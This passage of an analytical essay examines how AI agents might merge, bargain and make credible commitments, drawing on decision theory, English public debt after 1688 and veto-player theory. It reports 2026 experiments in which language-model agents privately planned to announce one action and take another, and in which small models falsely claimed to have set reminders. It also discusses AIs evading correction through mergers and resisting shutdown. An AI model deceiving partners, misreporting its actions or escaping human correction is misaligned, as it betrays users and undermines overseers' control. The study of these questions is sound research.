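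If the weights start equal, Row's share is now 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and Column's is 0.2. The successor scores giving Row the cake at 24, halving it at 20 and giving it to Column at 6, so it gives Row the cake, as the two agents agreed. After a dry day, Row's weight would be 0.2 and Column's 0.8, and Column would get the cake. If the two agents have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

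The shifts compound. If Row and Column repeat the same forecasts every day and it rains for ten days, Row's weight will be about a million times Column's (4^10 = 1,048,576). Column accepted these terms because it expected dry weather. By the tenth day it would like to back out, much as Parfit's hitchhiker would like to keep his money once he reaches the city. The only thing stopping Column is that it has already handed over its resources.

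### Is the successor still coherent?

This successor has no cycles in its choices, and it sticks to its plan. But it doesn't combine one set of beliefs with one set of values, as an ordinary maximizer does. Its choices fit a utility function only if that function scores combinations of weather and cake and counts Row's enjoyment four times as much in rain as in dry weather, even though neither Row nor Column cares about the weather itself. Critch shows that the successor acts as if an imaginary coin toss had decided both how the world works and whose utility function is the right one to pursue. Anyone who deals with it has to track its weights as well as its goals, because news can change what it will do.

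Dai noticed part of this problem soon after proposing mergers. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) points out that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational successor but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and suggests that the standard definition of rationality is too narrow.

Dai had originally planned to average the two agents' probabilities as well as their utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, defend such averaging with the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore want to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that a society needn't honour an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs. If it honours only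 agreements about options whose probabilities everyone accepts, averaging becomes possible again.

That is a good argument about what a society should do, but it is weaker when applied to a voluntary merger. Row and Column each expect 24 from the bet on the weather and 20 from a successor that averages their forecasts and halves the cake, so they might choose the bet even if an outsider thinks it foolish.

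When agents merge by averaging their beliefs, the timing of the merger also matters. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives a version of the duel in which the gentlemen learn that neither has a better weapon. If they average their beliefs before the news and then update the average, the first man has an 83% chance of being the stronger. If they update separately and then average, he has a 72% chance. With Dietrich's utilities, a duel is the better choice at 83% but not at 72%. A group that re-averages its members' beliefs whenever they learn something can therefore reverse its own plans, and others can exploit it. A successor that averages once and then updates on its own avoids this, but its makers could still disagree about whether to merge before or after the news. Dietrich proves that a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes a root, gives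 the same answer in either order.

Critch assumes that the agents have already learned all they can from each other's views and still disagree. In a model that lets agents be unsure of their own probabilities, Nakamura proves that even a slight difference in what they consider most plausible is enough for the impossibility. But the theorem doesn't measure the loss. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, the bet on the whole cake is worth only 18 to each agent, so they would rather halve it. Pooling evidence before a merger could therefore remove much of the practical problem, if both sides share it honestly.

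### Differences in patience

Merging can also turn two time-consistent agents into one time-inconsistent agent. In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. If the merged agent adds the two scores, working every day is worth 3.0. Playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.2, so the agent plays today. The next day it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.0.

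*Collective dynamic choice* (2015) reports that the problem is general, because if people differ at all in their time preferences, every efficient way of combining their utility functions is time-inconsistent unless it makes one of them a dictator. But a successor can avoid this inconsistency if it remembers when it started and keeps discounting from that date. On the second day, it then values play at 0.25 and work at 0.27, so it works from then on, as planned. Pitis proposes a scheme of this kind that adds one number for each goal. The drawback is that the impatient agent's influence shrinks every day, as a poor forecaster's does under Critch's rule.

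### Models without utility functions

Current language models don't contain explicit utility functions that could be added together. Researchers can fit one to a model's choices, but Mazeika and colleagues found that models often depart from it when they answer open questions. A successor that maximized the sum of two fitted functions might therefore serve neither model well. If future agents contain separate networks that score outcomes, a successor could run both and add the scores without understanding either network. It would still need to put the scores on a common scale, so the problem of the doubled figures would return. Dai replies more generally that agents could negotiate a successor without any formula. That avoids utility functions, but the single check looked easy because there was a simple formula to check.

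One model can already read several people's requests in plain language and make decisions for all of them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The coordinator also did better in the other three settings.

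Better instructions closed much of the gap. In a clinic where agents booked urgent patients, three added rules raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without those rules. In a software project where agents competed to get their changes into a release, teams reached 97% of the best possible value when they knew the release manager's order of priority and had a leader who dropped the last item. These teams apparently needed a shared ranking more than they needed to become one agent.

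The experiments leave out the hardest parts of a merger. Paliskara and colleagues decided how much each job was worth, so nobody had to bargain over weights. The agents also didn't have to give up resources to a successor they might not trust.

### Getting both agents to hand everything over

Dai's single check covers the successor but not what each agent has kept back. Suppose Row and Column each have 5 hours of computing time and agree that the successor will split the total equally. If Column hides one hour, the successor divides the other nine into 4.5 each, and Column ends up with 5.5. Hiding an hour gains Column half an hour whatever Row does, and the same is true for Row. The handover is itself a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agents need some other commitment device to ensure that both hand over everything.

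The two agents could transfer their assets in small instalments, like Schelling's donors to the Red Cross, or use an escrow program that releases nothing until both have deposited their share. They could also design the successor to punish concealment. If it takes 3 hours of computing time from an agent when it discovers a hidden hour, hiding is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery is above one in six. But a copy of Column hidden on another machine may be harder to find than an hour of computing time, and verifying the successor has the same drawbacks as any other inspection.

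Alternatively, two agents that can rewrite themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function and keep their own assets. Dai thought that a trusted third party could check that both had done so. A growing society of such agents might then stop short of complete union, because the last two groups would have no third party to check them.

Agents face these difficulties only once, so merging might still be worthwhile for agents that expect to make thousands of deals. But an agent that agrees to bad weights or trusts a flawed successor can't undo the mistake, whereas if a partner breaks a promise, the agent can find another partner.

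### Agents that humans can correct

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, by Dai, raises a different objection. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. If an AI's successors must be corrigible too, it seemingly can't merge with an AI that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If Column merged with a corrigible Row, it would put all its resources under the control of Row's overseers, who could then shut down the successor or rewrite its goals. If both agents are corrigible but answer to different people, the successor could receive contradictory corrections.

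Dai worries that if the ability to merge is a large advantage, other systems will outcompete corrigible ones, and developers will be tempted to make systems that nobody can correct.

One answer is for the overseers to join the negotiation. Critch's paper is about this kind of case, in which two nations or a married couple jointly acquire a machine to act for both. The two sides could agree to change the machine only jointly. Alternatively, Row's overseers could be allowed to revise the part of the sum that represents Row, but not its weight. Column would still be exposed, since Row's new goals might conflict with Column's far more than the old ones did. Either way, people have to agree on terms and verify them, which makes the merger somewhat slower and more laborious.

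Corrigible agents can also continue exchanging promises. Suppose Row's overseers cancel 5% of its commitments and Row keeps the rest. In the turn-taking Prisoner's Dilemma, this lowers Column's payoff by only 0.15 points on average, so Column would still take the deal and could ask for that much in compensation. How much corrigibility handicaps an agent therefore depends on how much merging would have saved compared with exchanging promises. That saving is largest for agents that deal with each other constantly and already agree about most of the facts.

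## Can internal division make a commitment more credible?

Two agents that merge no longer need to promise each other anything, but their successor still has to make promises to outsiders. Its unity may make those promises less credible, because an agent that needs no one else's consent to make a decision can also reverse it alone. For example, one American president joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and the next president left it without one.

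If several parties must consent before an agent can break a promise, any one of them can keep it in force by refusing. But needing their consent also makes it harder for the agent to make a promise in the first place. Requiring two signatures on a company's cheques, for example, makes the company harder to rob but slower to pay its bills.

### Lending to a king

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) made England the standard example. The Stuart kings, who ruled for much of the 17th century, got most of their loans by threatening lenders. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. A year later he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8%, and did not repay the loan until 1628.

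A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this reason fails in wartime, when he may not survive to borrow again. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation needs at least a 50% chance of another round. A perfectly patient king in that position would therefore repay if he had a 90% chance of keeping his throne and default if he had a 40% chance, even though his preferences were the same in both cases.

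In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Afterward, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament could not spend money alone, because only the Crown could propose expenditure. In 1694 a group of lenders to the government became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so the government could not easily default on an old loan and keep drawing on a new one.

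North and Weingast give these figures for government debt and for the interest on selected long-term loans.

| Year | Debt | Interest on long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| **1688** | About £1 million | No long-term loans; 6% to 30% on short-term ones |
| **1695** | £8.4 million | 8% and 14% (1694) |
| **1697** | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| **1720** | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| **1730** | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

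Government debt grew from 2% or 3% of national income to about 40% in nine years, mostly to pay for a war with France. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the new government because people with wealth to lose had gained a veto over default.

### Whose veto?

The interest rates are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688. They rose and fell with Dutch rates, and were no lower than the rates paid by European countries that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Their findings do not explain why borrowing grew, but if the new arrangement did eventually bring rates down, they suggest that lenders were slow to trust it.

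In *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, Stasavage (2002) argues that having several vetoes is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. A single assembly will repay its debts if lenders control it. Adding a second assembly may not prevent default if landowners control both and the government taxes land to pay its lenders, as was the case in England. In 1715 some reformers in France proposed a limited monarchy because it would make the royal debt easier to repudiate.

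Stasavage argues that English lenders were repaid because they belonged to the Whig party. Financiers held only 10% to 15% of the seats in the House of Commons, but Whig landowners voted to repay them, and even to raise the land tax, in return for support on religion, the royal succession and war with France. Party leaders could punish members who defied the party.

The government's credit rose and fell with the Whigs' fortunes. In 1710 the Tories took over the ministry and then won the Commons by a landslide. Between July and early November, Bank of England shares fell by 20%. The government had to pay more for long-term loans, and in 1711 it made holders of its short-term navy debt accept shares in the new South Sea Company instead. Interest rates fell once the Whigs controlled both houses in 1715, although peace had also returned by then. North and Weingast's selection of loans has a gap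 between 1707 and 1721, so it misses this episode. In Stasavage's statistical estimate for 1690 to 1730, rates were about 2 percentage points lower under full Whig control than under full Tory control, but the estimate rests on few loans.

Stasavage also describes a case where a veto causes a default. If tax revenue suddenly falls, the government can keep paying only by raising taxes or cutting other spending. Anyone with a veto over those measures can cause a default by blocking them. The Bank of England reduced this danger. More and more of the government's money passed through the Bank, so the lenders who owned it could withhold funds after a default. The government could not revoke the Bank's privileges unless every veto holder agreed. This may explain why interest rates were low between 1701 and 1708, when the Whigs controlled the House of Lords but not the Commons.

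A veto is also useless if there is a way around it. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a draft chapter by the political scientist Gary Cox, treats commitment as a property of each promise, not of a whole state. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more. Earlier buyers kept their titles, but the price fell to £220. Cox defends 1688 as a turning point because Parliament gained control over all such escape routes at once, after decades of closing them one at a time.

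Cox's chapter also gives a formula for the value of a constraint. Let *P* be the chance that the government will be unable to revise a promise on its own. A buyer who is neutral about risk should pay

$$E(V)=P\,E(V_{\text{bound}})+(1-P)\,E(V_{\text{free}})$$

where the two terms on the right are what the buyer expects from a bound government and from a free one. If those are £100 and £40, the promise is worth £70 at *P* = 0.5 and £94 at *P* = 0.9. The government could therefore spend up to £24 per promise on making its division of powers more reliable and still come out ahead.

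### Delegates, parliaments and veto players

People can also divide a decision on purpose by sending someone else to bargain. Schelling writes that the principal can give the delegate instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, or choose a delegate whose interests differ from the principal's own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

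Suppose a seller values a car at $8,000 and a buyer values it at $11,000. The seller hands the sale to a dealer who earns a bonus only if the price is at least $10,000. If the buyer knows this and cannot reach the seller, the buyer's best option is to pay $10,000. But the buyer could also send a delegate with orders to pay no more than $9,000. The delegates would then fail to agree, and the buyer and seller would lose the $3,000 joint gain from a sale. *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining* (Dekel, 1990) shows in a two-period model that bargaining through delegates with limited flexibility can create costly delays. Fixed instructions strengthen a commitment not to concede, but make it harder to reach a deal or respond to news.

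International treaties have a similar structure. In Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), a leader plays a "two-level game", bargaining with foreign leaders at one table and with domestic groups at another. The set of agreements that would win approval at home is the leader's *win-set*. Suppose two countries, Row and Column, are dividing 10 points, and each leader would accept 3 or more. Row could end up with anything from 3 to 7. If Row's parliament will reject anything below 6, Row's leader can truthfully say that a lower offer would fail at home, and the range shrinks to between 6 and 7. If Column's parliament also insists on 6, no treaty is possible.

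A leader may also sign in good faith and then lose the vote at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate refused to ratify it. Requiring ratification therefore makes a signature less reliable. Once a treaty is in force, the legislature can make it more durable, but only if leaving also requires its consent.

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory that covers these cases in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Suppose two veto players set a tax rate. One wants 3%, the other wants 7%, and each prefers rates closer to its own. If the rate is 5%, any change would make one of them worse off, so the rate stays. If it is 9%, both would agree to cut it to 7%.

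A third player who wants 4% would make no difference in either case, because this player would accept any change that the other two accept. A third player who wants 10% would block the cut from 9%. Adding a veto player can therefore make a policy more stable but never less stable. It has no effect when the new player's wishes lie between those of the existing players, so a second house full of landowners gives a lender little extra protection if the first is also full of landowners.

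### A committee inside one agent

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth applied similar reasoning to single agents, modeling an agent as a committee of subagents. Each subagent has its own utility function and can veto any change, so the agent accepts a trade only if no subagent vetoes it. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 forum post by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example in which the two of them share a pizza.

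| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mushroom** | 2 | 1 |
| **Pepperoni** | 3 | 2 |
| **Anchovy** | 1 | 3 |
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell will swap mushroom for pepperoni, since both prefer pepperoni. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because Wentworth objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because Lorell does. They are deadlocked between anchovy and pepperoni in the same way. If the pair were indifferent between anchovy and each of the other toppings, they would also have to be indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni, but they prefer pepperoni. So their preferences as a pair are incomplete.

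Nobody can money-pump this committee, because it never accepts a trade that makes either member worse off. Wentworth argued that any agent with consistent but incomplete preferences can be modelled as such a committee, and that financial markets are a real example. A market has no single utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and no trader will willingly become poorer.

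Such an agent has the same strengths and weaknesses in making commitments as a divided government. If it holds a contract that one subagent values, an outsider can't tempt it away with an offer that only the other subagent likes. But it won't sign a new contract that would leave either subagent worse off, even if the other would gain a great deal.

### Why the committee might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last, after the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that the subagents would do better by making a contract with each other. Suppose that on half of all days the pair starts with mushroom and is offered anchovy, and on the other half it starts with anchovy and is offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, the pair refuses every offer, so Wentworth averages 1.5 and Lorell averages 2.

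Now suppose Wentworth gives up the veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell gives up the veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They eat anchovy on half the days and pepperoni on the other half, so Wentworth averages 2 points and Lorell 2.5. Each gains half a point, and the committee now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract needs adjusting if the offers are unbalanced. If the pair starts with anchovy on 80% of days, Lorell's average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots when the contract is signed. If Lorell has only a one-in-four chance of giving up the veto, the pair can expect to eat anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. Each then gains 0.2 on average. They argue that the same method works whenever two options are ranked and a third is unranked against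 both, so committees would tend to turn themselves into agents with a single utility function.

If AI systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, this would matter for safety as well as for bargaining. Thornley, who disputes the coherence theorems, proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. With such an incentive, those preferences may not stay incomplete.

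The post lists several weaknesses in its argument. The subagents think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. If they expect different offers, they may not find odds that suit them both, although they could perhaps bet on the difference. The value of a topping may also change over time, for instance if the pair hopes to trade it for sausage later, so the contract may need to be a flexible policy instead of a fixed ranking.

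Critics also argue that an agent's preferences can be incomplete because it lacks information or computing power, in which case it contains no subagents who could bargain. They repeat Thornley's point that an agent can avoid predictable losses by planning ahead. In the pizza example, the pair does badly because it votes on each offer separately. If it voted on whole plans, both members would approve a plan to accept the two trades, and the pair would still have no general preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But on a mushroom day, Wentworth would have to accept anchovy (worth 1) in place of mushroom (worth 2). The plan works only if the pair has plan consistency, or a contract with the same effect.

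These replies seem to refute the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, but they don't refute the narrower claim. If an agent really does consist of subagents with vetoes, and those subagents can easily bind themselves to one another, they can often gain by giving up some of their vetoes.

### Dividing a software agent

An artificial agent's designer can choose which parts it has and what each part controls. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) doesn't require agents to maximize expected utility. The tools it lists that AIs might develop include software that separates an agent's basic commitments from a "renegotiation wrapper". For example, one component could hold the commitment "accept no less than half of the computing time". The wrapper would state the conditions for reopening that demand, such as the other side having made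 an incompatible one. A partner could then check a short list of conditions without having to understand everything the agent might say while bargaining.

Leskelä doubts that such parts would stay separate. Small modules may be easier to inspect than a whole mind, but in a complex world an agent could use a trustworthy module in underhand ways. For instance, the wrapper might be sound while another part of the agent feeds it false reports about the other side's demands. Human brains are probably quite modular too, but that hasn't made people transparent.

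Delegates can be just as hard to verify, so Leskelä suggests training one for a particular negotiation while the other side watches. That could make the delegate's aims credible, but carrying out the deal would probably take a more capable agent, whose training the other side didn't watch.

### When division helps

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when an agent's parts disagree. Suppose Row has promised to answer cooperation with cooperation, but each part of Row has an 80% chance of wanting to break the promise. Column will cooperate only if the chance that Row keeps it is above one third.

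| How Row decides | Chance that Row keeps its promise | Does Column cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| **One part decides alone** | 20% | No |
| **Any of three independent parts can block a breach** | 49% | Yes |
| **Any of three parts can block a breach, but all want the same thing** | 20% | No |
| **Three independent parts must all approve keeping the promise** | 0.8% | No |

Division helps in the second row because a breach needs three approvals (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It hurts in the last row because keeping the promise needs three approvals (0.2³ = 0.008). Vetoes are therefore best suited to promises to leave something alone, such as a deposit or a border. They can also help with a promise that requires new action, if the action happens automatically unless every part agrees to stop it.

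The third row describes a particular danger for software. Three copies of one language model with the same instructions would probably face the same temptations, so a developer who wanted independent vetoes would have to give them to parts with different aims.

Different aims are still not enough to make a promise credible if the parts can compensate each other. Row gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose one part gains 4 of those points and another loses 2. The losing part will veto the breach unless the other offers it 3 points for its consent. Both then come out 1 point ahead, and Row breaks its promise as a unified agent would. Stasavage notes that landowners could have bought off some of the lenders in the same way. So internal contracts that are easy to make would let Wentworth and Lorell's committee act as one agent, but they would also remove its advantage in making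 promises to outsiders.

A veto holder protects a promise more reliably if it would lose more from a breach than the other parts of the agent would gain, or if those parts have nothing to offer it. For example, a short program that releases a deposit only on a fixed date has no goals, so the other parts can't bribe it, though they may still try to change its clock.

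## Do language-model agents keep promises that nothing enforces?

A veto, a court or a readable program can enforce an agent's promises. Language-model agents often have none of these and just tell each other what they will do. Game theorists call such unenforced announcements cheap talk. An agent that maximizes its own score has no reason to follow through on one unless future dealings depend on it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often language models follow through anyway.

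### Announcements that the researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with groups of three to five agents. In one game, three fishers share a lake and each can catch up to five fish. If together they catch more than nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets any. A model might be told that it had publicly announced a catch of two fish and that the other two fishers had each announced four, and then asked how many fish it would actually catch. The model played each game only once, and nothing penalized it for breaking an announcement.

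The researchers asked each question five times and took the most common answer. On average, models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Some of these breaches helped everyone. In the fishing example, the announced catches add up to ten and would destroy the lake, so a model that catches one fish instead of two saves the lake and gains a fish. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could profit only at the group's expense.

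The 56.6% should be compared with the rate for a model that ignores its own announcements. The design paired every announcement the model could have made with every situation it could face, so such a model would match its announcement by chance half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six options. It would break 66.7% of its announcements on average, whether it maximized its payoff perfectly or chose at random. The average model kept its word only about ten percentage points more often than a model that ignored its announcements.

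| Model | Announcements broken | Agreement between runs | Breaches explained without mentioning the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 68.2% | 95.6% | 39% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 66.7% | 86.5% | 83% |
| **GPT-5** | 63.9% | 87.2% | 45% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 58.9% | 83.7% | 42% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 56.6% | 98.0% | 26% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 56.6% | 87.8% | 19% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 55.5% | 90.7% | 81% |
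| **DeepSeek-v3.2** | 54.0% | 78.3% | 47% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 29.4% | 69.1% | 59% |

GPT-5-mini matched the baseline exactly at every group size. It was close to a pure maximizer, since it almost never passed up a breach that would have helped it without harming the group. Its explanations also rarely mentioned the announcement, which is consistent with its choices but is weak evidence because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

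Models that answered more consistently from run to run were not more likely to do what they announced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most consistent answers but broke nearly twice as many announcements as Qwen3-30B, which gave the least consistent ones. Among the other models, the two measures had little relation. Claude also broke announcements when doing so lowered its own payoff. In one game, agents decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them attend. With three agents, Claude did the opposite of its announcement every time, which reduced its payoff in half of the cases.

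Two features of the design probably raised the number of breaches. The prompt told the models to maximize their outcome, so in some of the breaches they were following instructions. The models also hadn't chosen their announcements, so they may have treated them as less binding.

### A plan, an announcement and an act

Much the same team let agents make their own announcements in a second study. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put five agents in a group for ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

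1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would announce.
2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the announcements before its own.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its final action.

The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the next round's planning prompt. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of game and model. For groups in which every agent ran the same model, the table gives the share of announcements that were broken and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that were already in the private plan.

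| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Splitting a restaurant bill** | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| **Going to the bar** | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| **Fishing** | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| **Volunteering** | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| **Paying into a shared pool** | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
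| **Joint project** | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across scenarios. GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of its announcements in the restaurant scenario but fewer than one in six in the joint project, while Claude's rate ranged from zero to 61.9%.

The incentives explain part of this. In the restaurant, an expensive dish brings 5 more points of enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of that. Ordering it therefore gains the diner 3.8 points whatever the others do. Yet each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, which makes this a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the joint project, each agent receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. If all five announce the maximum effort of 5 and the others keep to it,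 an agent gets 5 points by doing the same and 4 by dropping to an effort of 4, so it gains nothing by breaking its promise. The Claude agents chose maximum effort in every round.

### Keeping to the plan and breaking the promise

In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, they had privately planned over 90% of the breaches beforehand. A typical plan in the restaurant was to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. These agents followed their plans closely but almost never kept their promises.

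In each cell, the first figure is the share of decisions that matched the agent's private plan, and the second is the share that matched its announcement. The figures come from the published breakdown of breaches and cover the three games with two options.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Splitting a restaurant bill** | 99.9%, 3.3% | 99.5%, 73.3% | 99.4%, 1.6% |
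| **Going to the bar** | 61.5%, 50.7% | 68.4%, 63.4% | 100%, 1.4% |
| **Volunteering** | 53.7%, 70.8% | 64.4%, 38.1% | 90.5%, 34.3% |

In the restaurant, GPT-5.2 followed its plans in 99.9% of its decisions, as McClennen's resolute chooser would, but it had promised something other than what it planned. Greater plan consistency would not have helped its partners, since it would only have made the other 0.1% of decisions match those plans.

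In the restaurant, the partners would have gained a lot from reading the plan, which predicted GPT-5.2's order almost perfectly. In the volunteering game, the plan was right only 53.7% of the time, and the public announcement was more accurate.

Shi and colleagues stress that an agent's written plan is generated text and may not reflect the computation behind its action. The design also encouraged agents to act as planned, because the prompts for the announcement and the final choice both repeated the agent's private plan, which it could copy. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Hiding the plan at the final stage would show whether agents keep to it without a reminder.

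### Changing course after hearing the others

In the volunteering game, a volunteer gets nothing, everyone else gets 1 point if somebody volunteers, and everyone loses 5 points if nobody does. GPT-5.2's breaches in this game were different because only 4.5% of them appeared in its plan. Usually it announced what it had planned and then did the opposite.

This may be less erratic than it looks, because the best choice depends on what the others do. An agent that planned to volunteer gains a point by backing out if another agent volunteers. The planning prompt also asked how the agent would react to the announcements, so an agent that changed its action may still have been following the rest of its plan.

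Backing out of a promise to volunteer is dangerous when several agents do it at once. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to over 30% in later ones, while its average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. Claude and Llama started worse. In the first round, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents said they would volunteer, but no agent of either model did so in any trial, and all of them lost 5 points.

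### Broken and kept announcements that mislead

A group can still do well when its members break their announcements. The five Llama agents in the restaurant game broke 98.4% of theirs by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, close to the 3 points from mutual cooperation and well above the 2 from the Nash equilibrium. The five GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many announcements, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and got exactly 2 points.

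Llama's announcements were also informative. The Llama agents did the opposite of what they announced 98.4% of the time. Because there were only two options, a partner that learned to reverse the message could predict their actions as well as if they had kept their word at that rate. The agents still gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, close to the minimum, although they were cooperating almost perfectly.

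Keeping announcements can be equally unhelpful, because it helps a partner only if the agent announces that it will cooperate. All the Claude agents in the restaurant game broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92. Their payoff stayed at 2 points because they still ordered the expensive dish and had only begun to announce it first. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude also became more honest in the shared-pool game, where full cooperation would have yielded 7.50. Claude's average payoff there rose from 5.00 to 6.07, while GPT-5.2's fell from 5.12 to 5.03.

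### When models treat announcements differently

The researchers also mixed models in the same group. One Llama agent in the restaurant with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. They widened when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

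Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how the models treat announcements. On their account, Llama behaves as if announcements were binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others announce that they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude behave as if announcements were not binding, so they order the expensive dish and leave Llama to share the bill. An agent that trusts announcements loses more when it hears more of them, which would explain why announcing last didn't protect Llama.

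The mismatch is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. In all-Llama groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though everyone had announced the expensive one, which is hard to reconcile with treating announcements as binding. It may just have a habit of ordering cheaply. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's payoffs imply that it chose the cheap one about 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% of the time with Claude. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more than the others, which is evidence against the mismatch.

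Groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2 had no such gap. Both models ordered the expensive dish and got 2 points. In some of these groups, the agents broke about 90% of their announcements in the first round and none by the fourth, and average trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. The agents had come to agree on what announcements meant, but they gained nothing from it.

A mismatch can also help one side without hurting the other. In the bar game, groups of Llama agents nearly always said they would go and then stayed home, leaving the bar empty. When one Claude agent played with four Llama agents, it averaged 7.40 out of a possible 10 points. The Llama agents scored about zero, as they did when they played only with each other.

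The mismatch makes it harder for agents to agree on the terms of a commitment. Before they can judge whether a promise is credible, each needs to know whether the other regards it as a promise. Even two perfectly coherent agents could disagree about that. The agents in the experiments had no instructions on what an announcement meant, so it is unclear whether a shared definition would close the gaps.

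### Promises that the agent could not have kept

An agent can also fail its partner without being tempted to. If a chatbot that cannot start itself says "I will remind you tomorrow", nothing will happen tomorrow unless the user writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted such promises in replies to 293 requests, such as those for reminders, for callbacks or to remember something for next time.

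Tang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% the model promised something it could not do, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it had not, as in "Done! Reminder set". The much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies. Its rate was lower mostly because it told users what it couldn't do. An automatic checker running on GPT-6.1 Sol made these judgements, so that model graded its own replies. The checker tended to count too many failures. After correcting for this with human labels, Tang and colleagues put the small models' rate at 31.5% or more.

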